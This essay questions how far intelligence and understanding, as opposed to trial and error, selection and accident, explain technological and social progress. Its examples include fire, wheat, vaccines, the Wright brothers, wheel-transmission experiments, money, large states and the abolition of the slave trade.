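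ArtDependence's *Groundbreaking Discovery shows Earliest Evidence of Fire-Making* quotes Ashton as crediting the fire-makers with "knowledge of the properties of flint, pyrite and tinder". Nature Asia (2025) reports only that they may have understood pyrite. If they did carry it to the site, they knew what would happen when they struck it, and planned for it. That is causal knowledge, though not very deep, and we can infer little from it about how the method began. A toolmaker who happened to hit flint with pyrite would have seen sparks, and the clever part would have been thinking of a use for them. After that, picking the better method was easy, because it was obvious whether a fire caught. Nobody could explain burning until the 1770s and 1780s, when the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier showed that it consumes oxygen.

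### Wheat

The ears of wild wheat shatter when they ripen and scatter their grain on the ground, while those of domesticated wheat stay whole until someone threshes them. A few genes cause this difference, and plants with tough ears are rare in the wild. People who cut ripe wheat lose grain from the brittle ears but very little from the tough ones, so if they sow some of what they bring home, next year's field will contain slightly more tough-eared plants, even if nobody notices.

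A little arithmetic shows how fast it could go. Let *r* be the amount of grain that harvesters recover from a brittle plant, as a fraction of what they get from a tough one. Wheat mostly fertilises itself, so both kinds more or less breed true, and each harvest multiplies the ratio of tough plants to brittle ones by 1/*r*. For tough plants to go from one in a million to 99% of the field, that ratio has to grow about 99 million times, which takes

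ln(99,000,000) / ln(1/*r*) years

| Grain recovered from brittle plants, relative to tough ones | Years to reach 99% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 |
| 90% | 175 |
| 99% | about 1,800 |

Wheat and barley seem to have taken much longer to domesticate than the minimum of 20 to 200 years that Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies estimated in 1990 after studying harvests of the wild plants. In *How Fast Was Wild Wheat Domesticated?* (2006), Ken-ichi Tanno and George Willcox examined ancient remains of the ears and found that tough ears took more than a thousand years to become dominant. Some later estimates run to two or three thousand years.

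Such a slow change suggests that farmers weren't choosing tough ears on purpose. A farmer who spotted one and sowed only its grain could have filled a field with its descendants in a few years. But the slowness doesn't prove that nobody tried. Early farmers may have cut their wheat before it was ripe, swept up fallen grain, or replaced lost seed with grain from wild stands after a bad year, and any of these would have slowed the change.

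Shahal Abbo, Simcha Lev-Yadun and Avi Gopher argue that domestication was quick and deliberate. Their best evidence comes from lentils and peas. Most seeds of the wild plants lie dormant in the year they are sown, so a field of wild lentils would yield barely as much seed as went into it. Growing them makes sense only if farmers had found and kept plants whose seeds sprouted straight away. This is a good argument that early farmers knew their plants and chose among them, but it is less persuasive about the ears of wheat, which would have changed even without deliberate selection. Deciding to sow at all also took foresight, since it meant burying food and waiting months for a harvest. Intelligence probably had a lot to do with the start of farming but rather little to do with the trait that turned a wild grass into a crop. The variants arose through mutations in the wheat, harvesting with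 sickles did much of the selecting, and the rules of heredity stayed obscure until biologists took up Gregor Mendel's work in 1900.

### Smallpox

People ended smallpox through prevention rather than with a drug, and they began by deliberately infecting one another. In China, India, Africa and the Ottoman Empire, healers put material from smallpox sores into healthy people's skin or noses, which usually caused a milder illness and then protected them. Cotton Mather, a minister in Boston, learned of the practice from Onesimus, a West African man he held as a slave. When smallpox reached the city in 1721, the physician Zabdiel Boylston inoculated about 240 people. Six of them died, or roughly 2.5%, compared with about 14% of those who caught the disease naturally. Those who volunteered may have been healthier to begin with, but the gap is large, and people could act on it without knowing what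 smallpox was.

Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, started from another piece of local knowledge. Dairy workers believed that cowpox, a mild disease they caught from cows, protected them from smallpox, and a farmer named Benjamin Jesty had infected his own family with it in 1774. In 1796 Jenner took matter from a milkmaid's cowpox sore and scratched it into the arm of an eight-year-old boy. Weeks later he gave the boy material from a smallpox sore, and the boy did not get smallpox. Jenner had tested an existing idea, and he went on to publish the results and spread the method. He knew nothing of viruses or antibodies, and thought cowpox came from a disease of horses' heels.

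The final campaign against smallpox, which the World Health Organization stepped up in 1967, relied more on understanding. Its planners knew that smallpox had no animal host, that nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, and that survivors were immune. They could therefore work out that the disease would die out if they broke every chain of infection. In Nigeria in late 1966, William Foege and his colleagues had too little vaccine for everybody, so they traced each case and vaccinated the people around it. That worked well enough to become the main strategy. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. The planners varied the method, judged it by counting cases and understood why it worked, at least at the level of who infects whom, without needing to know how a vaccine acts inside a cell.

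### Aeroplanes

Yudkowsky's view fits aeroplanes best. Wilbur and Orville Wright designed their 1901 glider from published figures, and it lifted far less than they had calculated. The formula they used was

lift = *k* × wing area × speed² × *C*

where *C* depends on the shape and angle of the wing and *k* is a constant for air pressure. The accepted value of *k*, 0.005, went back to eighteenth-century work on windmills. From measurements with their own glider, the Wrights got about 0.0033. Take 300 square feet of wing in a 20-mile-an-hour wind, with *C* at 0.5. The old constant gives 300 pounds of lift and the new one 198, so a glider that weighs 240 pounds with its pilot should fly according to the first figure and stay on the ground according to the second.

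The constant explained only part of the shortfall, because *C* was also wrong for their wings. In the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end, and made balances for it out of bicycle spokes and hacksaw blades. They tested as many as 200 model wings and measured a few dozen carefully. Their 1902 glider behaved much as the new figures predicted, and they flew with an engine in December 1903.

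The Wrights varied the wings themselves, chose among them by measurement and could predict how a new wing would perform, but they couldn't have explained why a curved wing lifts. Mathematicians in Germany and Russia were working out that theory in the same decade, and the Wrights did without it. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti describes how engineers who lack a theory can make progress by changing one feature of a design at a time and recording the results. This method takes a lot of reasoning about how to search for a good design, but it doesn't require knowing why the design works.

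### The wheel experiment

Ancient toolmakers left no record of what they thought they were doing. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues published an experiment in which they tracked a technology as it improved and tested at each step what people understood about it.

The technology was a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each of its four spokes carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle, which made it easier to spin, and on where its centre of mass began, since it started faster if that point was high and towards the downhill side. Moving a weight outwards can improve the start, but it also makes the wheel harder to spin.

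French students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five attempts, and everyone except the first in a chain could see the previous person's last two arrangements and how fast each had gone. On their final attempts, the first students in the chains produced wheels that took about 29 seconds on average, while the last students' wheels took about 25. The best possible wheel took a little over 23. The students then looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which of each pair would be faster, or whether there was no difference. The first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last 4.5, compared with the 3.3 expected from guessing.

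In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person, but the wheels improved no faster. Most of the theories were incomplete or irrelevant. Students who inherited one about the weights' distance from the axle did better on questions about distance and worse on questions about balance. Students with such a theory mostly built balanced wheels, so they rarely saw what an unbalanced one could do.

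### Did the learners understand more than they showed?

Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, repeated part of the experiment in Lyon. The wheels again improved along the chain, but this time so did people's understanding. The team explains in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that they had suspected a problem with the original test. "No difference" was never the right answer, yet people probably assumed it would be right about a third of the time. The team wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that option, and added a control group that never worked with the wheel. People who had worked with the wheel understood it better than the controls, even if they had inherited nothing.

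The objection to the test is fair, but it doesn't fully explain the disagreement. If people did answer "no difference" a third of the time, the highest score they could expect would be about 6.7, and any improvement would look a third smaller but wouldn't disappear. Yet scores went from 4.6 in the first generation to 4.5 in the last. The small number of students may matter more. Derex's team estimated the change in score per generation at between −0.34 and +0.25, so understanding could have risen by a whole point over the four steps of a chain without their detecting it.

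Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues followed up in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022) by giving learners only partial or degraded information about earlier wheels. The wheels still improved, and the learners' understanding improved with them. Learners can't copy details they never see, so they must have worked some of them out.

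Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people. Scores on the choice between pairs rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed. The theories people wrote down improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test had been wrong from the start, because people practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. That is a reasonable criticism, although each person also read the previous person's theory, so some of the improvement in the theories may have come from copying. The set-up was also very different from a workshop, since participants moved sliders on a screen and many did not at first notice the real wheel in front of them.

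All these studies measured understanding alongside speed, so they could not show whether understanding made the wheels faster or good wheels taught people how wheels work. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex avoided this problem by controlling whether there was anything to understand. They put 900 people into chains of five and gave them one of three tasks. Some adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four sliders with no mention of a wheel, but earned the same reward as the matching wheel would have. The rest moved the same sliders, but the experimenters had shuffled the rewards at random, so no pattern connected settings with rewards and reasoning was useless.

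Rewards rose along the chains in all three conditions. With the shuffled rewards, they rose by about 1.3 pence per generation, out of a possible 40, purely because people kept whatever happened to do well. People who had a pattern to find earned about 11 pence more than that throughout. Some of this advantage was luck, since beginners tend to set all four sliders alike, and a balanced wheel always rolls. So Saral and colleagues ran the experiment again with one weight twice as heavy and the goal reversed, so that the slowest wheel won. The advantage fell to about 3.9 pence, while copying alone added about 1 penny per generation. Having a pattern to reason about therefore raised rewards by about as much as four generations of copying alone. It helped mostly in the first three generations, when there were large, obvious gains to find. Seeing an actual wheel made no difference to the rewards.

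This is the best evidence of the group, because it varies the opportunity to reason and holds most other things constant. It supports Derex's original claim that a technique can improve without understanding, but also shows that reasoning speeds up improvement a good deal. The design probably makes copying look weaker than it is, since each generation had only one person. But participants were also told exactly how well each attempt did, whereas with a real bow somebody has to notice that it shoots better than the last one.

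The dispute is partly about what "technical reasoning" means. In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Heyes complains that Osiurak and his colleagues never settle whether it is a special way of thinking or ordinary reasoning applied to objects. If it is ordinary reasoning, she argues, the experiments show only that people in present-day Western societies tend to reason when they use tools. She also suggests that people may learn technical reasoning from others, as they learn to read. Children in Vanuatu copy the pointless steps in a demonstration more faithfully than American children do, which would be unexpected if all humans automatically looked for the cause. If Heyes is right, causal reasoning is partly a product of culture as well as a rival explanation for progress. SapienCE's *The Cultural Roots Of Human Cognition*, from a Norwegian research centre, similarly notes that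 primates and crows have some grasp of cause and effect, but that humans also absorb a huge amount of causal knowledge from one another.

### Bows and cassava

Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood (2021) interviewed skilled bow-makers among the Hadza of Tanzania, who hunt with bows, about the trade-offs in bow design. For example, a change to the string that makes the arrow faster can also make the bow vibrate more. The researchers compared the answers with engineering research and found that the bow-makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others. GPS Daily's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology* quotes Harris as saying that complete understanding is not necessary, but that some key features of the bows and arrows were more likely to go with causal knowledge.

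So people can make excellent bows without being able to explain everything about them. But the interviews don't show how much the inventors of each feature understood. Someone may have worked out the reason for a rule long ago, and makers today may follow the rule without ever having been taught the reason. They may also know how to do things that they can't explain to an interviewer.

Cassava is a more extreme case. The root feeds hundreds of millions of people, but bitter varieties release cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling the roots alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but enough cyanide can remain to cause harm over years. A clever cook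 who tried skipping the tedious steps would save hours and see nothing go wrong. Henrich concludes that she is safer trusting tradition than her own reasoning. Portuguese traders took cassava to Africa without the Amazonian methods, and some communities there still suffer from chronic cyanide poisoning.

People who eat bitter cassava do understand some of the danger, however. In *The Importance of Being Bitter* (1998), Linley Chiwona-Karltun and colleagues reported that women farmers in Malawi knew that bitter roots were dangerous without processing, and grew them partly because thieves and animals left them alone. Outbreaks of konzo, a paralysis of the legs that doctors link to cyanide from cassava, tend to come during droughts and wars, when hungry people shorten the processing. Bitterness is a useful warning, so a cook who processes the roots until they no longer taste bitter is acting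 on a sensible theory, but the loss of bitterness is not a reliable sign that she can stop.

Nobody recorded how the full Amazonian procedure came about, so that is also unclear. Cooks could hardly have picked the safer recipe by comparing outcomes, because the effects of slow poisoning appear years later and have many possible causes, whereas people in the wheel experiment saw a result within half a minute. Perhaps people copied healthy families, or perhaps some steps caught on because they make better flour.

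### When knowing why began to pay

Knowing why a technique works helps when somebody wants to change it. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the example of imaginary archers who believe that hawk feathers make the best arrows because hawks fly fast. Their arrows fly well, but if hawks are scarce, they don't know what to use instead. Once one of them realises that the twist of the feather matters, they can use turkey feathers and start asking how much twist is best and where on the arrow to put it.

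The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, bases his account of modern growth on this advantage. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he distinguishes prescriptive knowledge, or instructions for doing something, from propositional knowledge, or knowledge of how the world behaves. Propositional knowledge includes scientific theories, but also tables of measurements and craftsmen's observations. Every technique rests on some of it, if only the knowledge that the technique works, and Mokyr calls this its epistemic base. If the base is narrow, people can use the technique but have trouble repairing it, adapting it or seeing what else it could do. In his view, this is why earlier bursts of invention died out. From the eighteenth century, first in Europe, advances in each kind of knowledge began to bring advances in the other. Steam engines, for example, led the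 French engineer Sadi Carnot to ask in 1824 what limits the work an engine can get out of heat, and the science that grew from his answer helped others design better engines.

Vaccines fit this account well. After Jenner's test of 1796, smallpox remained the only disease with a vaccine for more than eighty years. Many able doctors would have liked another, but they didn't know how vaccines worked, so they could only have looked for other mild cattle diseases like the cowpox Jenner had used. Then Louis Pasteur, who knew that microbes cause disease, learned how to weaken them, and within about six years he had vaccines for chicken cholera, anthrax and rabies. As the story is usually told, he found the first weakened microbe by luck, when an old culture of chicken cholera failed to kill the birds. Because he understood the role of microbes, he saw that he could weaken other germs on purpose.

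In Yudkowsky's four examples, the delay between having a method and being able to explain it gets much shorter over time.

| | Method in use | Basic explanation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making fire | At least 400,000 years ago | 1770s and 1780s, oxygen | About 400,000 years |
| Domesticating wheat | More than 10,000 years ago | From 1900, genetics | About 10,000 years |
| Inoculating against smallpox | 1500s or earlier | 1880s and 1890s, germs and immunity | At least 300 years |
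| Aeroplane wings | 1903 | 1902 to 1918, theory of lift | Almost none |

Four examples from an essay are not a fair sample of technology, and the dates depend on how deep an explanation has to go. Aspirin is one late exception, since chemists sold it from 1899 but nobody knew how it relieved pain until 1971. The spinning machines that began Britain's industrial growth in the 1760s owed very little to science, and historians who doubt Mokyr often point to them. He replies that clever mechanics had produced bursts of invention before, and that historians need to explain why this one didn't stop.

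Understanding would matter more as techniques become more complicated, partly because the number of combinations to search by trial and error grows exponentially with the number of parts. The experimental wheel had four parts with 12 settings each, so someone who knew nothing about it would face 12⁴ = 20,736 possibilities. If the parts worked independently, someone who knew that could find the best setting of each in turn, in 4 × 12 = 48 trials. With ten parts, there would be about 62 billion possibilities, but the informed search would take only 120 trials.

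The parts of a bow or a wheel usually don't work independently, and finding out how they interact takes instruments, records and mathematics that no Stone Age toolmaker had. For most of history, people faced search problems that were too big to solve quickly by trial and error and too complex for anyone to reason through. They made progress by keeping small improvements over a very long time. The Wrights could break the problem of flight into lift, control and propulsion, and test 200 model wings in a wind tunnel without building 200 aeroplanes. They were probably no cleverer than the people who first hafted a spear, but they had inherited a formula with a constant in it, and people can find and correct errors in a formula.

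## Were social institutions designed?

Yudkowsky's premise covers social as well as technological progress, so intelligence has to explain courts, currencies and parliaments too. The simplest explanation would be that clever people thought them up. But nobody can test 200 legal systems the way the Wrights tested 200 model wings in a wooden box. Institutions, the rules that people in a society expect one another to follow, also don't work for one person alone. A better bow helps a hunter even if his neighbours keep the old kind, but a coin is useless to someone whose neighbours won't accept it.

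### Results that nobody planned

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), called institutions "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". He wrote that the first man to claim a field and leave it to his heirs did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law. Ferguson also distrusted stories about founders such as Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta. He thought such men had acted among people already inclined towards the same institutions, and later got the credit for existing practices.

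The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek made Ferguson's phrase famous. Contemporary Thinkers' *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design* (1967) reproduces a passage in which he blames the ancient Greeks for dividing everything into the natural and the artificial. A language fits neither group, because people create it by speaking but nobody designed it. Hayek also used the example of a footpath. The first person to cross a field picks the easiest line, the next finds that line slightly easier to follow, and eventually a path forms. The path depended on human minds, since each walker had to look and choose where to step, but they only wanted to get across and none of them planned a path.

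Ferguson and Hayek were therefore denying that anyone had a plan, but intelligence could still have played a part, because many people solving their own small problems can use a lot of it between them. Still, Hayek did not think a cleverer planner would do much better than a dull one. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and buyers use less, without needing to know which of the two happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*, the planner's basic problem is missing information rather than a lack of computing power, because there is no fact about the right price until people buy and sell. This is a strong argument about prices, but it is much weaker against a plan to ban something, which requires far less information.

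Hayek also applied the idea of undesigned order too broadly. Online Library of Liberty's *The Best of the OLL #18* lists language, morals, law, writing and money as his examples. But individuals have designed writing systems. King Sejong of Korea introduced a new alphabet in the 1440s, and Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who could not read English, had devised a script for his own language by about 1821. Both men already knew that writing existed, which made their task easier.

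### Did anyone imagine money?

In his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky writes that the human species "imagined money into existence" and that money exists because we keep believing in it. Belief explains why a banknote keeps its value, since people accept it only because they expect others to accept it from them, but how money began is a separate question.

The Austrian economist Carl Menger, in *On the Origins of Money* (1892), argued that money could arise without anyone imagining it first. Suppose people trade 100 equally common goods, and each person has one and wants another. The chance that a stranger both has what you want and wants what you have is about 1 in 10,000, so you can expect to meet about 10,000 people before trading. If everyone accepts salt, you need about 100 meetings to sell your goods for salt and another 100 to buy what you want, or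 200 in all.

Money's usefulness doesn't explain how people came to accept salt as money in the first place. Menger argued that some goods are always easier to sell than others. The owner of corn can sell it at a fair price on almost any day, while the owner of astronomical instruments may have to wait or take a loss. A trader with goods that are hard to sell therefore benefits from swapping them for something easier to sell, even if he has no use for it. Others see him prosper and copy him. Each new person who accepts the good makes it easier to sell, until everyone accepts it. Precious metals became money in most places because they last, divide easily and are cheap to carry for their value. Governments later improved money by minting coins and setting standards, but in Menger's view they did not create it.

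Intelligence matters in Menger's account because the "most discerning and capable" traders acted first. But they only had to see a better bargain for themselves, and everyone else could learn from their success.

Menger's historical evidence was poor. He argued that people would have remembered an event as striking as the creation of money by law, but money may well be older than any record. A bigger problem is that anthropologists have never found a society whose economy ran on barter. *The Trade Theory of Money* (Fauvelle, 2025) explains why with the example of a fisher who needs a flint blade. The neighbour who makes blades gives him one, knowing that he will share his fish if she ever goes hungry. People who know each other can keep track of favours, so they don't need money to trade.

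The main rival theory traces money to debts and governments. Hudson's *The Archaeology of Money* describes how a unit of silver in ancient Mesopotamia was set equal to a month's ration of barley, which gave people a single measure for debts of different kinds. Rosenswig's *Understanding money* (2024) similarly argues that money is primarily a unit of account rather than something to trade with. The anthropologist David Graeber proposed that coins paid for armies, and that markets grew up as a result, according to Science News' *Conflict reigns over the history and origins of money*. If this theory is right, officials designed at least part of the monetary system.

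Archaeology does not support the strongest version of either theory. Many peoples of western North America used shell beads as money, and no state controlled the region where they traded. A Spanish visitor to California in 1792 described how the Chumash measured strings of beads around the wrist and extended middle finger. A merchant travelling some 700 kilometres between the coast and what is now Arizona could have bought food and blankets with beads along the way. Fauvelle concludes that money can begin in trade between strangers, who can't rely on future favours. On this account, Menger's mechanism can work without a whole economy based on barter. However, the clearest descriptions of people spending beads date from after Europeans arrived, so archaeologists have to infer earlier use from how many beads they find, how uniform the beads are and how far they travelled.

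Europe provides a second case. *The introduction of coinage in Europe did not change pre-existing monetary patterns* (2024) compares 6,485 pieces of broken bronze from about 1500 to 800 BCE with 1,335 coins of the Roman Republic. In both groups, small weights are common and large ones rare, in much the same proportions. Random breakage can also produce that pattern. The stronger evidence is that many of the bronze pieces match multiples of a standard weight of about ten grams. The people who broke the bronze had no state, but weighing had reached Europe from the Aegean, so they may have borrowed part of the idea from societies with palaces and officials. Rosenswig also disputes that bronze was money in this sense.

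Money probably began more than once and in more than one way. The phrase "imagined into existence" fairly describes money that starts with an official equating silver with barley, but it is a poor description of money that starts with traders accepting beads because the next village will take them.

### Large states

Historians have explained the growth of large states by farming, irrigation, trade, class conflict, religion and war. Peter Turchin and colleagues tested these explanations against one another in *Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity* (2022), using Seshat, a world history database with century-by-century data on some 370 societies in 35 regions. They measured a society's complexity by its scale (including population and territory), the number of levels in its hierarchy, and how specialised its government was.

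They then looked for factors that predicted how complexity would change. In simplified form, their model was

complexity next century = *a* × complexity now + *b* × neighbours' complexity + *c* × farming + *d* × military technology + other factors

Turchin and colleagues tested more than 100,000 of the 131,072 possible combinations of 17 factors. Because large states tend to stay large, a factor counted only if it improved on a forecast from present complexity. The best-supported model combined productive farming with military technology, especially the iron weapons and cavalry that spread in the first millennium BCE.

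Farming can feed soldiers and officials, but the role of weapons is less obvious. Turchin explains it by selection among groups. When neighbours become more dangerous, societies that can raise larger armies and keep more people working together tend to conquer the others or force them to adopt similar institutions. Large states can spread this way even if nobody sets out to invent one. The people who first fought on horseback, for example, wanted to win fights and steal cattle, and had no reason to think about tax administration.

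The team's data have drawn heavy criticism. In 2019 many of the same researchers used Seshat to argue in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods came after large societies, not before. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the analysis had counted missing data on this belief as absence of belief, and the original researchers retracted the paper in 2021. The 2022 study asked a different question, but early societies without writing leave gaps in any database. Historians have also objected that Seshat reduces disputed questions about a society to a single code.

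A factor that precedes growth and helps predict it may not be a cause, because something else could have produced both. Causation could also run the other way, since strong states can afford better weapons. The Inca ruled perhaps ten million people without iron or horses, so neither was necessary for a large state. The study is decent evidence that war and farming mattered across much of the Old World, but much weaker evidence of how much they mattered.

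People deliberately designed even some of the institutions that spread through war. In the fourth century BCE Shang Yang, a minister in the Chinese state of Qin, reorganised its land, taxes, army and criminal law to make it stronger. Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BCE, after more than a century of war, and its institutions spread across China, rather than its rivals', because it won.

### Marriage rules and their side effects

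A plan can also achieve its goal but have its most important effects on something else. From the fourth century, the Western Church, the branch of Christianity that became Roman Catholicism, restricted marriage between relatives. By the eleventh century it forbade marriage even between sixth cousins, though it relaxed the rule in 1215. It also opposed polygamy and marriage to a dead brother's widow.

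In *The Church, Intensive Kinship, and Global Psychological Variation* (2019), Jonathan Schulz, Henrich and two colleagues argued that these rules broke up Europe's clans. People who could not marry within their extended family had to find partners, allies and business associates outside it. The researchers proposed that, over centuries, this made people more individualistic, less conformist and more willing to trust strangers. To test the idea, they counted how many centuries each population had spent under the Western Church before 1500, measured how strongly its traditional family system bound relatives together, and compared both with 24 psychological measures.

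Countries with longer exposure to the Church had weaker kinship ties and tended to show the predicted psychology. Many of the measures had a correlation with kinship of around 0.5, which is large for social science but accounts for only a quarter of the variation (0.5² = 0.25). The association also appeared among regions of Europe and among the children of immigrants who grew up in the same European countries. Those comparisons are more convincing than comparisons between countries because they hold constant more of the laws and economic conditions people live under.

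There are still good reasons for doubt. Countries that spent longest under the Western Church also share much else, such as Frankish rule, early towns and later wealth. Neighbouring countries resemble one another, so they aren't fully independent cases. Small households may have been common in parts of north-western Europe before the Church enforced its rules. There are no medieval surveys of trust, and much of the kinship data describes societies in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, long after the supposed cause.

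If Schulz and colleagues are right that the Church's marriage rules made people more individualistic, it is hard to say whether anyone designed that result. Bishops wrote the rules on purpose, and the anthropologist Jack Goody suggested that the Church benefited because people without close heirs left it their land. But no bishop banned cousin marriage in order to make later generations more individualistic.

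### The constitution of the United States

Ferguson wrote that "No constitution is formed by concert, no government is copied from a plan." Twenty years later, 55 delegates met in Philadelphia and wrote a constitution in less than four months. They wanted to replace an arrangement in which the states shared a Congress that could not tax. In the first of the *Federalist* papers, Alexander Hamilton told readers they would decide whether societies could establish good government by "reflection and choice" or must always depend on "accident and force".

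The US Constitution was designed, even in a strict sense of the word. Before the Constitutional Convention, James Madison studied earlier confederations, using crates of books that Thomas Jefferson had sent from Paris, and listed the faults that had weakened them. The delegates then wrote a constitution intended to correct such faults. It gave the new government the power to tax, created courts and an elected head of state, and included a procedure for amending it. The government it described began work in 1789.

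A follower of Ferguson can reply that the delegates took most of the parts from English law, colonial charters and the constitutions of the states. They also had to bargain. Madison wanted a federal veto over state laws and opposed giving every state an equal vote in the Senate, but he lost on both. The delegates also did not foresee national political parties, and the states had to amend the voting procedure after two candidates from the same party tied for president in 1800. But engineers who design aeroplanes also borrow parts, compromise and fix faults after the first trial, so these facts do not show that the Constitution was not designed.

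The American constitution is an unusually successful example, however. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, 2009) found that national constitutions written since 1789 had lasted an average of 19 years. Many countries adopted a written constitution and later dropped it, so we can't judge constitutional design by the oldest one still in force. The American constitution also failed to prevent a civil war over slavery, which several of its clauses protected.

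### The abolition of the British slave trade

The campaigners against the British slave trade put their aim in writing and achieved it. In 1787 twelve men, most of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the trade. Thomas Clarkson travelled round the ports collecting evidence from sailors, and the campaigners printed a diagram of captives packed tightly into a slave ship. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with roughly 390,000 signatures. War with France then stalled the campaign. In 1806 the lawyer James Stephen got round the resistance with a bill that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to enemy colonies, which supporters could present as a war measure. In 1807 Parliament banned the whole trade.

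Eric Williams, a historian who later became the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, thought this account of abolition gave the reformers too much credit. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that slavery had helped finance British industry, but that the Caribbean sugar economy declined after American independence. British manufacturers no longer needed its protected market, and the planters had produced more sugar than they could sell. In his view, the campaigners mattered, but they won when powerful economic interests had stopped needing slavery.

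In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher used trade figures to argue that the British Caribbean made up a larger share of Britain's trade shortly before the abolition of the slave trade than it had before American independence. Britain had also recently captured Trinidad and the fertile lands of Demerara, where planters were eager to buy more slaves. If Drescher is right, Parliament abolished a slave trade that was still valuable and had good prospects.

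Later historians have found support for parts of Williams's case. David Ryden showed that a glut of sugar had left many planters in trouble in the years just before 1807. But this was a short crisis rather than a long-term decline, and while self-interest may explain why resistance to abolition was weak in 1807, it does not easily explain what Britain did next. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years. In 1833, when Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire, it voted £20 million to compensate slave owners.

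Like the campaigners in London, enslaved people acted deliberately. In Haiti they won their freedom by revolution between 1791 and 1804, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 made slavery look harder to maintain. The British plan did not achieve everything its supporters hoped for, since ships carried roughly three million more Africans across the Atlantic after 1807. But the law did stop most of the legal British trade, as its supporters had intended.

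### What people can plan

The speed of a change helps to distinguish planning from selection among groups. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used reports from New Guinea to estimate how often groups died out or scattered. They concluded that selection among groups would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread a single trait. Large states grew slowly enough to fit, as did any effect of medieval marriage rules, but the American constitution and the ban on the slave trade came about too quickly. Money does not fit selection among groups particularly well either, because Menger's traders copy successful individuals and no group has to defeat another.

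Plans work best when a government can order what it wants and check whether people comply. A naval officer, for example, can see whether a ship is carrying captives. It is much harder to order people to trust something. In the 1790s the French revolutionary government threatened severe punishments, at one point including death, for refusing its paper money, but the notes still lost almost all their value. People may obey an order to accept a note, but how much they will give for it depends on how they expect others to treat it later.

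Deliberate reform is therefore the best evidence that people produced social progress on purpose, but it is much weaker evidence that more intelligence would have produced more progress. Aristotle was one of the most able thinkers on record, and he defended slavery. The thousands of people in Manchester who petitioned against the slave trade in 1787 were presumably less able, but they had newspapers, a parliament to petition and a campaign to join.

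## What did climate, energy and other species contribute?

Progress also depended on things that no person made, including a steady climate, seams of coal and the chemistry of moulds. A steady climate can be a condition for farming, but people still have to do the farming. Coal is a resource, useful to people who can mine and burn it. Penicillin was closer to a finished solution, because moulds were making a substance that kills bacteria long before anyone looked for one. When people find a solution that already works, we have less reason to credit it to their intelligence, though they still have to recognise what they have found.

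### Why nobody farmed in the ice age

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger argued that agriculture was impossible in the Pleistocene, the age of glaciers, but mandatory in the Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,600 years ago (*Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, 2001). Layers of Greenland ice preserve a chemical indicator of past temperature, along with dust from dry regions. Both varied widely during the last ice age, often with sudden warm or cold spells lasting a decade or two. Sediments off California show that the water temperature varied by about 8°C in the ice age and only 2°C since. Plants also grew more slowly in the ice age because the air held less carbon dioxide, about 190 parts per million compared with 250 at the start of the Holocene.

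In such a climate, droughts and floods that now come once a century might have come once a decade. A granary can get people through a winter but not through several failed harvests in a row. Foragers could switch to whichever plants were doing well that year, so they had little reason to specialise in one or two. Farming also takes a long time to develop. Even in the Near East, where it developed quickly, the move from unspecialised foraging to farming villages took about 4,000 years, and an ice-age climate would have changed many times in that period.

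The best evidence for a shared cause is that so many peoples began farming separately after the ice age and none is known to have done so before. Richerson and colleagues counted about ten independent origins. They judged the best-known ones independent because each region began with its own crops and had no farming neighbours. *Let’s go fishing* gives at least eleven, and *Cultural transmission and ecological opportunity jointly shaped global patterns* mentions attempts in up to 19 areas between 12,000 and 4,000 years ago. Take only seven, and suppose that each was equally likely to happen at any time in the last 50,000 years. The chance that all seven would fall in the last 12,000 is

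(12,000 / 50,000)⁷ ≈ 1 in 22,000

So something probably changed for all of them, but it need not have been the climate. Many archaeologists thought that human numbers had slowly built up until foraging could no longer feed everyone. Richerson and colleagues replied that populations grow much too fast for this. Let *z* be the population as a share of what the land can support, *z*₀ its starting value and *r* the growth rate without crowding. In a standard model of growth, the time needed to get from *z*₀ to *z* is

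(1/*r*) × [ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)) − ln(*z*₀/(1 − *z*₀))]

A population that starts at 1% of the number its environment can support, and grows at about 1% a year before slowing as it nears that limit, reaches 99% of it in about 920 years. Modern humans had tens of thousands of years to become crowded before they began farming, so crowding can't explain why farming began when it did.

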